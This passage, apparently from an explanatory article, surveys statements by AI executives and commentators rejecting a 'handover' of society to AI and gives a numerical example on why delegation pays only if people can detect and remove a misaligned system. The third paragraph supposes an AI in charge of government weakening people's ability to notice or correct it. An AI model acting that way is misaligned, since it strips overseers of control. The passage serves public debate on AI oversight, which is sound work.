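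Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and according to Castro, Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

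All three men reject a handover of society to AI, and all run businesses that automate more and more work. Their statements are mostly about formal authority. In the statements quoted, none of them explains how people would judge advice from a system much more capable than they are. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks helps, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that automating enough tasks could change who governs.

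The comparison with self-driving cars is weakest on reversal. A city can count crashes over millions of similar journeys and withdraw its permission if they rise. Suppose a country gives an AI some public function, and would gain 1 unit a year if the AI were well aligned but lose 10 a year if it were not. If the chance of misalignment is 15 per cent, a permanent handover loses 0.65 units a year on average, or 32.5 over 50 years. If the country could detect a misaligned system and remove it after one year, it would instead gain 41 units on average over the same period. Delegating is therefore worthwhile in this example only if people keep both the ability to notice the problem and the power to act on it, and a system in charge of government could weaken either.

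Despite Amodei's denial, Williams wrote in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (5 December 2026) that one can reasonably infer support for a handover to AI from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture that people across the AI industry expect AI to sideline humans, and that they share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. The Harvard Crimson covered the lecture in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

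In *Being Against Handoverism* (4 December 2026), Mowshowitz argued that the companies have no better plan than a handover. He wrote that every alternative he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky was less sweeping in 2012. He allowed that an advice-only system might be the right design, but thought building one safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.
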